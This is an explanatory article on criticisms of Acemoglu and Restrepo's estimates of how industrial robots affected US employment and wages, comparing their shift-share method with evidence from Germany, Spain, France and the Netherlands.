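# Criticisms of Daron Acemoglu's automation economics and the robots-and-jobs evidence

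## The task model and the US robot estimate

Economists have argued for about a century over whether machines destroy more work than they create. John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment" around 1930, and Wassily Leontief later doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Neither prediction came true, but the spread of robots and computers revived the worry. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, formalized it in a model in which machines take over particular tasks from workers. They estimate that industrial robots lowered US employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. Other economists dispute whether robots caused those losses and whether a result about local areas holds for a whole country. Some also argue that the model undercounts the new kinds of work that technology creates.

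The model and the estimate both come from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared 722 local labour markets that received robots at very different rates because their industries were very different. An earlier draft (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) had circulated for three years before publication and gave noticeably different national figures.

### How the task model works

In a task model, output comes from many tasks, each done by workers or machines. Making a car, for example, involves welding, painting, moving parts and checking the finished vehicle. Robots are technically able to do only some of these tasks, and automation in the model means that the range they can do grows. Firms give a newly automatable task to a robot only if it does the task more cheaply than a worker.

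Two forces then pull on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that workers did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when automation cuts costs and output grows, because the larger output still needs people for the tasks that robots cannot do. With a few simplifications, and leaving out a small effect of extra income on people's willingness to work, the change in employment in a closed local economy is

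change in employment = (P × π − D) × exposure to robots

where D is the strength of displacement, P is the strength of the productivity effect, and π is the cost saving: the fraction by which a robot undercuts a worker on the same task. D and P are positive numbers that depend on features of the economy such as how easily the supply of robots expands. Employment falls whenever π is smaller than D/P.

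The outcome depends on the cost saving because displacement is the same whether the saving is large or small. Suppose a firm pays workers $100 for a batch of welding. If a robot does the batch for $95, the welders lose $100 of pay and the firm saves only $5, which can go to lower prices or higher profits that might create demand for labour elsewhere. If the robot does it for $40, the welders lose the same $100, but the saving is $60. A robot that is barely cheaper than a worker is therefore the worst case for employment, while a much cheaper one may leave workers as a whole better off.

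Other kinds of technical progress do not have this downside in the model. Improving robots at tasks they already do, or adding ordinary machinery, displaces no workers and raises wages and employment. In the model, the harm to workers therefore comes from the transfer of tasks, not from investment or productivity growth in general. That transfer also lowers the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers, even when the industry grows enough to keep its headcount.

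*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes a third force, the reinstatement effect, which is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do. In this framework, new tasks always raise labour demand and the labour share, so the long-run future of work depends on whether new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. The equation above has no term for this effect. The robot study holds the list of tasks fixed and examines only what happens when robots take some of them, so new work would have to be measured separately.

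### Building the exposure measure

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry body that collects the data, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable and multipurpose machine. Typical robots weld, paint, assemble, package or move materials without a human operator. The definition excludes looms, cranes, lifts and conveyor belts, because they serve one purpose or need an operator, and it excludes all software. The study therefore leaves out much of what people call automation. Car makers had 38% of the robots in the data and electronics firms another 15%.

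The federation surveys robot suppliers every year and reports robot stocks by country and industry, but not by local area. So Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted local robot use with a shift-share design, which combines industry-wide changes (the shifts) with the local mix of industries (the shares).

They began with 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. For each they took the growth in the number of robots per thousand workers, with the 1990 workforce as the base. They then subtracted the growth that would have come simply from the industry producing more with its existing methods, an adjustment that matters little because there were so few robots in 1993. Next they turned to places. A commuting zone is a group of US counties treated as one local labour market, and census records show what share of each zone's workers belonged to each industry before the robots came. Exposure is the sum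 over industries:

exposure of a zone = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × industry's growth in robots per thousand workers)

Suppose, for example, that 10% of a zone's jobs are in an industry that gains 20 robots per thousand workers, and the other 90% are in industries that gain none. The zone's exposure is 0.10 × 20 = 2 robots per thousand workers. In the headline estimate, each unit of exposure is associated with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio, so the predicted fall is 2 × 0.39 = 0.78 points relative to a zone with no exposure. If the ratio rose by 2 points in the unexposed zone, the predicted rise in the exposed zone would be 1.22 points.

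Real zones differ by more than that. The gap between Omaha, a quarter of the way up the ranking, and Pittsburgh, three quarters of the way up, is about one robot per thousand workers. The gap between West Palm Beach, near the bottom, and Detroit, near the top, is about nine. To check that the predicted robots were there, the authors looked up the locations of robot integrators, the firms that install and program the machines, and found more of them in the more exposed zones.

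American firms may buy robots because of something else that also affects jobs. A strong union, for example, could push up wages in car plants and lead them both to automate and to hire less. The study deals with this through an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of robot adoption unrelated to other causes of job loss. The instrument is the same exposure measure, calculated from robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden and from each US zone's industry mix in 1970. These five countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, so an industry that adopted robots quickly in all of them probably did so because the technology had improved, not because of local conditions in the United States. The study excludes Germany because it was too far ahead to be a good guide to American patterns. The approach works only if no other shock hit the areas where these industries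 were concentrated at the same time, an assumption that critics have tested rigorously.

The European data also help make up for missing US data, because the federation's industry figures for the United States start only in 2004. The authors scaled up the growth from 2004 to 2007 to represent the fourteen years from 1993.

### The local result

The outcomes are hourly wages and the share of the population in private-sector employment, measured from 1990 to 2007 so that the Great Recession does not distort them. Wages are compared among workers of the same age group, sex, race and education, because average pay can rise merely because low-paid workers lose their jobs. The main specification also controls for each zone's demographics, dependence on manufacturing, exposure to Chinese imports and share of routine jobs.

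In zones with one more robot per thousand workers on the European-based measure, employment fell by 0.45 percentage points and wages by 0.88% relative to other zones. But these zones gained about 1.15 American robots per thousand workers. Dividing by 1.15 gives the headline local estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%. The standard error on the employment figure is 0.09, which implies a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

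Acemoglu and Restrepo translate this into about six jobs lost per robot. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand residents, and a fall of 0.39 points is 3.9 jobs per thousand residents. The six include jobs lost at other local businesses when laid-off workers spend less in shops and on building work. They do not suggest that one robot replaces six people on the factory floor, which is more than it plausibly could. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall on the European-based measure.

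As the model predicts, the losses fell on machinists, assemblers, welders and people who handle materials. Men lost more than women, and wages fell mainly in the lower part of the distribution. Roughly three quarters of those who lost work left the labour force. The authors found no group of occupations that gained, so the local productivity effect was too weak to produce detectable new hiring in tasks that robots could not do. They estimated that Chinese imports had about two and a half times the effect of robots over the same period.

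### From local to national

The local estimate comes from comparing places, so it misses effects that all places share and does not measure the effect of robots on the United States as a whole. Suppose robots make cars cheaper to build in Detroit. Buyers in Omaha pay less for a car and spend some of the savings locally, which supports jobs there. Shareholders across the country also spend the profits. These gains raise employment in Omaha, but in the regression they appear only as a larger relative loss in Detroit. Adding up the local losses would therefore overstate the national loss.

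To estimate the missing gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the task model to many zones that trade with one another. Households in each zone buy goods from all zones and services, such as haircuts, from local workers. Shipping goods costs nothing, so a price cut in one zone reaches all of them, and income from capital is shared nationally. This version adds terms for national income, national capital income and prices to the employment equation. The local regression estimates only the part that depends on a zone's own exposure, so Acemoglu and Restrepo have to calculate the rest from the model.

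Drawing on outside evidence, the authors assumed that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30% and does the work of three people, and they took from earlier research how readily buyers switch between goods from different places. Two quantities remained unknown: how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages, and how easily the supply of robots to a zone expands. The authors chose values for these that make the model reproduce the two local estimates, 0.39 points and 0.77%. They then calculated what the model implies when robots spread through the whole country.

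By this estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 3.3 workers per robot, or 400,000 jobs for the roughly 120,000 robots that the United States added between 1993 and 2007. Trade and shared capital income thus offset about half of the local loss. They do not offset all of it, in large part because the assumed cost saving is only 30%. With the same parameter values, the simple equation for a closed economy gives a break-even saving of about 63%, roughly twice the assumed figure.

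The national figure rests on many more assumptions than the local one, and Acemoglu and Restrepo ask readers to treat it with greater caution. It is also small because there were few robots. They cited a consultancy's aggressive scenario in which the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025, enough to lower the employment ratio by about 1 point. That did not happen. By the paper's conversion, it would have required some 630,000 additional robots, while the entire stock in US factories was 393,700, according to an International Federation of Robotics press release that The Gilmer Mirror reprinted as *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) put new installations in 2025 at 38,000. The boom took place elsewhere, and the worldwide stock reached a record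 5 million that year.

### The figures in the 2017 draft

The draft and the published article share a title, so their numbers are easy to mix up. All effects below are for one more robot per thousand workers.

| | 2017 draft | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 30th percentile of robot use in nine European countries | Average of five European countries |
| Local fall in employment ratio | 0.37 points | 0.39 points |
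| Local fall in wages | 0.73% | 0.77% |
| Local jobs lost per robot | 6.2 | About 6 |
| National fall in employment ratio | 0.34 points (low case 0.18) | 0.2 points |
| National fall in wages | 0.5% (low case 0.25%) | 0.42% |
| National jobs lost per robot | 5.6 (low case 3) | 3.3 |
| Total US jobs lost | 360,000 to 670,000 | 400,000 |

The local estimates barely changed between the draft and the published article, but the preferred estimate of national job losses fell by about two fifths, mostly because Acemoglu and Restrepo changed the model. The draft's main calculation had no separate sector for local services, so they had to attribute the whole local job loss to robots doing people's work, which implied that each robot did the work of about 6.5 workers. The draft's low case counted only the losses in heavily robotised manufacturing and treated the rest as local spending effects that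 would not carry over to the country as a whole. The published article added local services to the model, assumed that each robot produces as much as three workers, and arrived at a national figure close to the draft's low case.

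## Whether robots caused the US job losses

Zones with more exposure to robots lost jobs relative to other zones. Some critics, such as Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, accept the local result and mainly dispute what it implies for the whole country. Others doubt that robots were the cause, because robots went mostly to a few industries and anything else that happened to those industries would have affected the same zones.

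Much of this doubt comes from econometricians who study shift-share designs in general. They name the robot study as an example or describe problems that would apply to it, but they did not re-estimate it. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos, discussed below, however, reexamined the study's data.

### Two ways to justify a shift-share design

A shift-share estimate measures a causal effect only if either the shares (here, the local mix of jobs) or the shifts (industry-wide robot growth) are unrelated to other causes of job loss.

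Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018) worked out the argument from shares in *Bartik Instruments*, proving that a shift-share estimate is numerically the same as one that uses each industry's local share as a separate instrument and combines the instruments with particular weights. For car-making, this means comparing places with many car jobs to places with few, before and after robots arrive. The comparison is valid if employment would have changed by the same amount in both without the robots, even if employment levels differed. The same must hold for every industry that matters to the result.

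Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018) made the argument from shifts, here each industry's robot growth, in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*. If a lottery set each industry's robot growth, some places would have more of the high-growth industries than others only by luck, so the local job mix could be related to other problems without biasing the result. The argument needs many largely independent industries, none of which dominates. With only a few, the lottery could easily give the most robots to industries that were about to shrink anyway.

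The robot study fits neither argument well. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) names it among the studies for which the argument from shares is not plausible. A zone's share of jobs in car-making measures its exposure to robots, but also to everything else that happens to car makers. A 2013 study by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used essentially the same local shares to measure the effect of Chinese imports.

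The argument from shifts is limited by the small number of industries, since there are only 19 and car-making has 38% of the robots. Using the method of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that car-making accounts for between 50% and 90% of the weight in their main estimates, depending on the controls. The share of local jobs in car-making explains 67% of the variation in exposure between zones.

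Borusyak and colleagues advise against the argument from shifts when there are too few shifts to compare industries directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo made that comparison with 19 data points. Each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a 2.0% fall in an industry's employment, or 0.75% (standard error 0.35) after they controlled for Chinese imports and the broad type of industry. Both estimates are negative, but the size depends heavily on the controls. The causal claim therefore depends less on the design than on how well Acemoglu and Restrepo have ruled out particular rival explanations.

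### Shocks common to Europe and the United States

The European instrument filters out causes specific to the United States, but not causes that the United States and Europe share. If tougher world competition pushed car makers everywhere to buy robots and cut staff, for example, the European figures would reflect that competition as well as the technology.

One check for such a cause is whether the exposed zones were already in decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared robot exposure after 1993 with changes in employment between 1970 and 1990, scaled to the same number of years. The coefficient was 0.006 points (standard error 0.07), against −0.45 for the later period, which rules out an earlier decline close to that size. The test is weaker when every zone counts equally instead of in proportion to its population. The earlier coefficient is then −0.22 (standard error 0.15), and its margin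 of error includes a decline almost as large as the −0.52 estimated in the same way for the robot years. Controlling for each zone's change from 1970 to 1990 leaves the main estimate at −0.45.

Tests of earlier trends cannot detect a shock that began after 1990, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for the most obvious other causes of the job losses. Adding exposure to Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs changed the estimate only from −0.43 to −0.45. Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different industries, with a correlation of −0.39 within manufacturing. The results were also similar after controls for Mexican imports, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, which led in robotics and might have taken business from American firms.

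Falling demand is also unlikely to explain the job losses. The manufacturing industries that adopted the most robots (cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products) had the fastest growth in value added, at 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007. But other labour-saving changes made at the same time would also have let output rise with fewer workers. Controlling for computers and other capital barely changes the robot estimate, but none of the controls measures how factories reorganized their work.

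The choice of industry controls affects the estimate more than most of these checks do. Textiles, paper and printing, which the study calls light manufacturing, shrank quickly for reasons such as offshoring and digital media, and they bought few robots. Places that depended on them therefore lost many jobs despite having little exposure to robots. If the regression ignores this, the effect of robots looks smaller. This is a sound reason to control for each zone's share of light manufacturing, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do. They report that without this control the employment estimate is about 30% smaller, at roughly −0.3, but still statistically significant.

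### Car-making and Detroit

Because car-making has so much weight, the European instrument protects the estimate less than it seems to. If many industries had similar weight, a decline in one American industry would tend to be offset by growth in another. But car-making dominates and had the fastest robot growth in Europe, so any trouble specific to American car makers would fall on the zones with the highest exposure and look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their estimates may be sensitive to other shocks in car-making areas.

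Their simplest check drops the 1% of zones with the highest exposure. Seven of these ten zones, including Detroit, are in Michigan. The employment estimate grows to −0.57, and its standard error more than doubles to 0.14. Detroit and its neighbours therefore do not explain the result, although car plants in the remaining zones still could.

A more direct check is to split robot exposure into car-making and all other industries, and estimate both effects together. The table shows the results with the full set of controls and standard errors in brackets. The two-period version treats 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 as separate observations.

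| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers (European-based measure) | Car-making | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Employment ratio, 1990–2007 | −0.46 points (0.07) | −0.37 points (0.12) |
| Employment ratio, two periods | −0.57 points (0.05) | −0.45 points (0.18) |
| Hourly wages, 1990–2007 | −0.91% (0.12) | −0.72% (0.33) |
| Hourly wages, two periods | −1.49% (0.14) | −1.14% (0.74) |

The employment effect outside car-making is clearly negative and close in size to the effect within it. This is the best evidence that the study measures more than the decline of American car towns. The wage evidence is weaker, because the two-period estimate for other industries is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The employment evidence is also somewhat uncertain, because many plastics and metal firms supply car makers and could suffer from the same decline.

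Later researchers still treat car-making as the design's weak point. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) applies the same strategy to disability benefits and defends it with the argument from shares. It also adds checks specific to car-making, such as a control for the change in each zone's share of car jobs between 2004 and 2016. But robots may have changed the number of car jobs, and if they did, this control removes part of the effect being measured.

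### How precise the estimate is

The standard errors in a regression across places depend on which places are assumed to share unexplained changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for unexplained changes shared by commuting zones in the same state. But a car town in Michigan may have more in common with a car town in Tennessee than with a tourist town in Michigan. If so, the 722 zones contain much less independent information than the standard errors imply.

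Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed how serious this can be. They generated random shocks for 396 industries, combined them with the real job mix of the 722 US commuting zones, and tested whether the shocks appeared to affect real changes in employment, repeating the exercise 30,000 times. A sound test would find a false effect 5% of the time, but the usual test, with standard errors grouped by state, found one 38% of the time. With only 20 industries, close to the robot study's 19, it found one 56% of the time.

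In the version with 20 industries, the usual standard error was less than a third of the true spread of the estimates. If the robot study's standard error is too small by the same factor, the correct figure would be about 0.30 instead of 0.09, and the headline estimate of −0.39 would not be distinguishable from zero. But the fictitious-shock test had no control variables, while the robot study controls for manufacturing, light manufacturing, Chinese imports and routine jobs. These controls remove some of the shared industry shocks that cause the problem.

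Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with the procedure of Borusyak and colleagues, which allows for links between places with similar industries. They found no systematic difference and said the controls were the likely reason. When Adão and colleagues applied their own correction to the Chinese import study, the confidence intervals widened by 23% to 66% and the effects remained significant. The headline robot estimate would also remain significant if its standard error rose by 66%.

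This deals with the basic objection, but the correction itself may not work with so few industries, since it also assumes that there are many and that none dominates. With 20 industries, one of the two corrections that Adão and colleagues propose still produced false positives 12% of the time. The more conservative one did so 6% of the time, which is close to the correct rate.

### Effects that differ between places

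A robot may eliminate more jobs in one town than in another. De Chaisemartin and Lei (2021) proved in *More Robust Estimators for Panel Bartik Designs* that the regression can give the effects in some places a negative weight, so its estimate may not be an average of the local effects.

If zone A gains three robots per thousand workers and each one lowers the employment ratio by 0.2 points, the ratio falls by 0.6 points. If zone B gains one robot per thousand workers and it lowers the ratio by 0.6 points, employment falls equally in both zones. Zone A gained more robots but lost no more jobs, so a regression comparing the two would estimate an effect of zero, although robots reduced employment in both. This estimate gives zone B's effect a negative weight. Other combinations of robot gains and effects would make the estimate exaggerate the harm or even reverse its sign.

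De Chaisemartin and Lei list the robot study among those that use this type of estimator, but they re-analysed only the Chinese import study. There, the estimator gave negative weights to nearly half of the local effects. Their alternative estimator, which allows effects to differ between places, gave a small and statistically insignificant effect that differed significantly from the original estimate. They conclude that, unless one assumes the same effect in every place and period, those data do not show that Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment. This result does not apply directly to the robot study, because the weights depend on the data.

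Acemoglu and Restrepo do not calculate these weights, so their checks do not resolve the objection. Their results suggest that effects differ between zones. In the two-period version with a separate trend for each zone, the employment estimate is −0.51 when larger zones count for more and −1.01 when all zones count equally. Both estimates are negative and precise, but one is about twice the other, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

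The harm per robot could also vary systematically between places, shrinking as robots spread. Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, tested this by rerunning the regressions on the original data with an added squared term. They found signs of a U-shape, in which employment first falls with exposure and then rises, and concluded that the uniformly negative effect is not robust.

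Their numbers don't show that robots created jobs. In the regressions for 1990–2007, the squared term is significant only in the two versions without industry controls. The turning point in those versions is about eight robots per thousand workers, while the average zone has an exposure of 1.6 and the highest, Detroit, has about nine, so the predicted gains apply to almost no real place. The two-period regressions, including some with the full set of controls, give more support for a curve, so the harm per robot may well diminish as exposure rises.

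### Gaps in the robot data

The International Federation of Robotics leaves about 30% of the robots in its data unclassified by industry, although this percentage fell over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo allocated these robots to industries in the same proportions as the classified ones, which gives car-making the largest share. They also had to use a single total for North America, where the United States has over 90% of the robots.

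The lack of American industry figures before 2004 does not seem to matter much. The estimate of −0.45 uses only European robot data. The headline estimate moved only from −0.39 to −0.40 when the authors filled the gap using growth in the national robot total from 1993 to 2004 instead of scaling up the later figures.

The objection about unclassified robots is harder to dismiss. An instrument based on European data corrects for random errors in the American data, but not for a mistake that occurs in both. If most of the unclassified robots in every country were outside car-making, both measures would overstate the exposure of car-making zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates stayed negative when they tried several other versions of the measure, such as including all the European countries in the data or weighting robots by price. But none of these versions shows which industries used the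 unclassified robots.

### Later years and a different measure

The size of the effect depends on the period. The table gives Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of the effect of one more robot per thousand workers in the United States. All estimates include the full set of controls, and standard errors are in brackets.

| Period | Employment ratio | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 points (0.09) | −0.77% (0.15) |
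| 1990–2014 | −0.25 points (0.08) | −1.13% (0.17) |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 points (0.07) | −1.19% (0.19) |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 points (0.07) | −1.60% (0.19) |

Extending either period to 2014 makes the employment loss smaller and the wage loss larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages in the affected zones kept adjusting and that this reversed some of the initial job losses. If so, part of the headline loss of six jobs per robot was temporary. The estimate for 1990–2014 implies a loss of about four. The largest employment effect comes from 2000–2007, which is also when robot adoption in car-making accelerated and that industry had the most influence on the two-period estimates. Robots could explain this timing, but some other shock to car-making in those years could explain it equally well.

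The Century Foundation, a US think tank, studied the years 2009 to 2017, when the number of robots per thousand American workers rose from 0.75 to 1.81. Its researchers compared people with no more than a high school education across more than 250 metropolitan areas. Nationally, they found small employment gains for young men and for women over 24, and no effect on young women or older men. In five Midwestern states, however, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio of young people in this group by 3.5 percentage points, from about 35%.

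The researchers conclude that the strong recovery hid the harm from robots. They estimate that robots alone would have cut the employment ratio of these young Midwesterners from 34% to about 30%, whereas it actually rose to 45.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.39 points for the whole population, because they cover a group with an unusually high risk of losing work. The losses were also concentrated in the Midwest, which has the most robots but also much of the car industry, so the effect of robots is still hard to separate from that of the car industry.

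Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann found a more favourable effect on jobs in *Benign Effects of Automation* (2023). They used the text of US patents granted between 1976 and 2014 to identify inventions that automate work, and linked these to the industries likely to use them and then to commuting zones. Advances in automation raised local employment overall, because services gained more jobs than manufacturing lost. Their measure includes software and many machines other than robots, so robots could still have reduced employment while automation as a whole increased it. The study is therefore better evidence against applying the robot result to all automation than against the robot result itself. It also relies on the local mix of industries, so many of the same doubts about cause and effect apply.

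## Why results for Germany, Spain and whole economies differ

Even if robots caused the American losses, the estimate covers only local labour markets in one country. Critics often cite studies of Germany and Spain against it, but the Spanish study compares firms rather than places, and neither kind of comparison captures every job that robots create or destroy.

Suppose a car-parts maker in Ohio buys robots, cuts its prices and hires 10 people. A rival in Indiana loses orders and lays off 15. Car buyers spend the savings on other things, which creates 3 jobs around the country. Comparing the two firms, or their towns, would suggest that robots create jobs, although the country has lost 2 overall. If buyers had saved more on cars, the country might have gained jobs, and neither comparison would reveal that.

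### Comparing places: Germany

Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, against 1.6 in the United States, according to a 2017 column by four German economists that RIETI, a Japanese research institute, republished. In their full study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. They predicted each district's robot growth from its mix of 25 industries and used robot adoption in seven other European countries as instruments. Their job counts come from social security records, which leave out civil servants and the self-employed. They also controlled for trade with China and Eastern Europe and for investment in computers and communications equipment.

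The table shows their preferred estimates. The standard errors, in brackets, allow for links between districts with similar industries, as Adão and colleagues recommend.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Employment growth over 20 years | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.47% (0.29) | −1.7 |
| Outside manufacturing | +0.72% (0.46) | +2.0 |
| All sectors | +0.07% (0.18) | +0.3 |

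Job gains outside manufacturing made up for the losses within it. Neither effect is statistically significant at the 5% level with these standard errors, although both are with conventional ones. The evidence against a large net loss is stronger. Across all sectors, the margin of error runs from about two jobs lost per robot to two and a half gained, which excludes the American local estimates of six jobs lost (to 2007) and four (to 2014). With conventional standard errors, which are larger here, the range just reaches four jobs lost.

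An earlier draft, *German Robots* (Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, 2017), estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in all, which was 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment. The 2021 article lowers the estimate to 1.7 jobs per robot and gives no total. Without the control for computers and communications equipment, its estimate is still 2.0.

Dauth and colleagues describe German displacement as about half the American effect. But the two countries look more alike in manufacturing alone, which accounted for just over a third of the American employment loss, or about two of the six jobs lost per robot. They differ mainly in the rest of the local economy, where American commuting zones lost roughly four jobs per robot and German districts gained two.

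Nearly 90% of the German gain was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security firms. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers barely grew. Some of these business-service jobs may not be new. If a car plant outsources its cleaning, the records show a manufacturing job lost and a service job gained, even if the same person still does the work. The authors consider it possible that automation sped up such outsourcing. If it did, both the manufacturing loss and the service gain are smaller than they appear.

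The gain also came almost entirely from robots in car-making. One more car-industry robot per thousand workers raised employment outside manufacturing by 0.71%, compared with 0.07% for robots in other industries, while manufacturing losses were about the same for both. Germany exports many cars, and the trade control covers only China and Eastern Europe, so export success in other markets could have led car makers to buy both robots and local services. The American estimate has the opposite problem, since a decline among US car makers could make robots look more harmful than they were.

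Even a reliable local result would not establish the national effect. People who had worked in another region in 1994 account for about 29% of the gain outside manufacturing, and their moves may have left fewer jobs filled elsewhere. In the slides for *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), the same team noted that their method identifies only relative effects and that estimating a national effect requires a model.

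### Who bore the German adjustment

German manufacturers mostly reduced employment by hiring fewer young people. About half of the manufacturing job loss came from people who entered the labour market after 1994 and did not get factory jobs. Most of the job gains in services went to new entrants, so the typical adjustment was a young person starting work in a service firm instead of a factory.

Workers already in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant. Over 20 years, a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of robot exposure spent 171 more days with the original employer than one at the 25th percentile. But fewer workers moved to other manufacturing plants, so only those who stayed at their original plant gained job security.

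The 2017 column suggested that unions and works councils had accepted lower pay in return for job security. The 2021 article gives less support to that explanation. Workers who stayed at their plant earned more, and average earnings hardly changed. People who had to leave lost earnings, as did machine operators, who lost about 41% of one year's pay over 20 years in the same comparison between industries.

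Unions may still have protected jobs. In districts with above-average union membership, the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third of that elsewhere (0.26% against 0.75%). But the standard errors are 0.28 and 0.54, so the difference could be due to chance, and the authors caution that districts with more union members may differ in other ways.

Acemoglu offered another explanation in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in July 2026. He said that Japanese, South Korean and "to some extent German" car makers redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, creating new tasks, which American companies did not do. The German data fit this account. About three quarters of the increase in people staying at their plant came from workers who had changed occupation there, typically to less routine work. No matching US study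 followed workers within their plants, so his claim about American companies remains untested.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue, in *Demographics and Automation*, that ageing leads countries to automate, which helps to explain why Germany has so many robots. A robot that replaces a retiring welder displaces nobody, so the same machine could do less harm in an ageing country. Ageing is less useful for explaining the district results, because all of Germany was ageing and the study controls for each district's share of workers over 50.

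### Comparing firms: Spain, France and the Netherlands

The American and German studies infer local robot use from the mix of industries. *Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses direct reports from an annual survey that asked roughly 1,900 Spanish manufacturers whether they used robots. The data run from 1990 to 2016.

Firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive than others, so a simple comparison would count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of robots. The study therefore gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand, and compared how the two groups changed. Within four years, adopters' output rose by 20–25% and their employment by about 10% relative to non-adopters. Labour costs as a share of output fell by 5–7 percentage points.

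The 10% is a gap between two groups of firms, and it can arise even if adopters hire no one. If an adopter keeps its 100 workers while a similar rival shrinks from 100 to 91, the adopter is about 10% ahead and nine jobs have gone. Koch and colleagues found that when robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to half, firms without robots lose 10% of their jobs and more of them close. In a revised version, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) call their main result a partial-equilibrium effect, meaning it leaves out what happens in the rest of the market. Spanish adopters can therefore grow while their industry as a whole loses jobs.

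Acemoglu and Restrepo made this argument in reply to the firm studies. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), they and Claire Lelarge examined 55,390 French firms. Only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Hours worked at adopters rose by 10.9%, close to the Spanish figure for employment. But across the industry, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot use was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment, according to a summary on Robohub, a robotics news site.

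The French result is weaker evidence that robots caused the industry's losses. The working paper reported a negative overall impact on industry employment, while the published abstract reports only a "negative association". Import competition, for example, might lead an industry both to automate and to shrink. The industry figure also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

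Employment growth at firms that adopt robots is also hard to interpret because a firm that wins a large contract may hire people and buy robots to fill it. Its employment would then rise even if the robots themselves replaced workers. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found this pattern in French customs and employment records from 1994 to 2013. Firms that imported robots had been growing faster than others for five years before their first purchase. Their lead in employment gradually disappeared afterwards.

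To separate the effect of robots from that of demand, the study measured in advance how exposed each firm was to robots. The measure combined the share of a firm's workers in jobs that robots could do with the amount of robot equipment at other firms in its industry. More exposed firms later lost jobs relative to less exposed ones. A rough calculation from these estimates implies that robots lower employment at adopters by 2.8% a year relative to non-adopters.

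The warning about demand is better supported than that figure. The employment effect is no longer statistically significant when the authors include other lifting, handling and welding machinery, or when they use American data to measure each industry's robot use. The estimate barely changes when they drop every firm that imported robots. The remaining firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, since customs records do not show those purchases, but the exposure measure may also reflect some other trend in firms with many replaceable workers.

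Dutch records, which follow individual workers as well as firms, show that a firm can add jobs after buying robots while wages fall for some of its own workers. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) found that adopters' output rose by about 15% and their employment by 4% compared with similar firms between 2009 and 2020, while competing firms cut jobs. Wages fell by 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do and rose by 3.4% for others. About half of these wage effects reflected differences in who worked at the firms. Among the same people tracked over time, wages fell by 1% for the first group and rose by 1.5% for the second.

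### Comparing whole economies

Mishel and Bivens object in *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (Economic Policy Institute, 2017) that the national job-loss figure comes from a model whose assumptions they consider unrealistic. They were writing about the 2017 draft, but most of their objections also apply to the published version.

Their main objection is that the model assumes full employment, so everyone who looks for a job finds one. In the model, robots reduce employment because wages fall and some people choose not to work for less. But in the draft's own results, unemployment rose in zones with many robots. If jobs are scarce, employment also depends on total spending, which the government or the central bank could raise to offset some of the job losses.

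This objection does not show that the national figure is too high. Mishel and Bivens concede that robots could do more damage in an economy with unemployment, because robots shift income from workers to wealthier owners, who save more of it. They also note that the draft's local estimates were larger when the data included the Great Recession. In the published article, extending the period to 2014 reduces the estimated employment loss, which weakens this part of their case.

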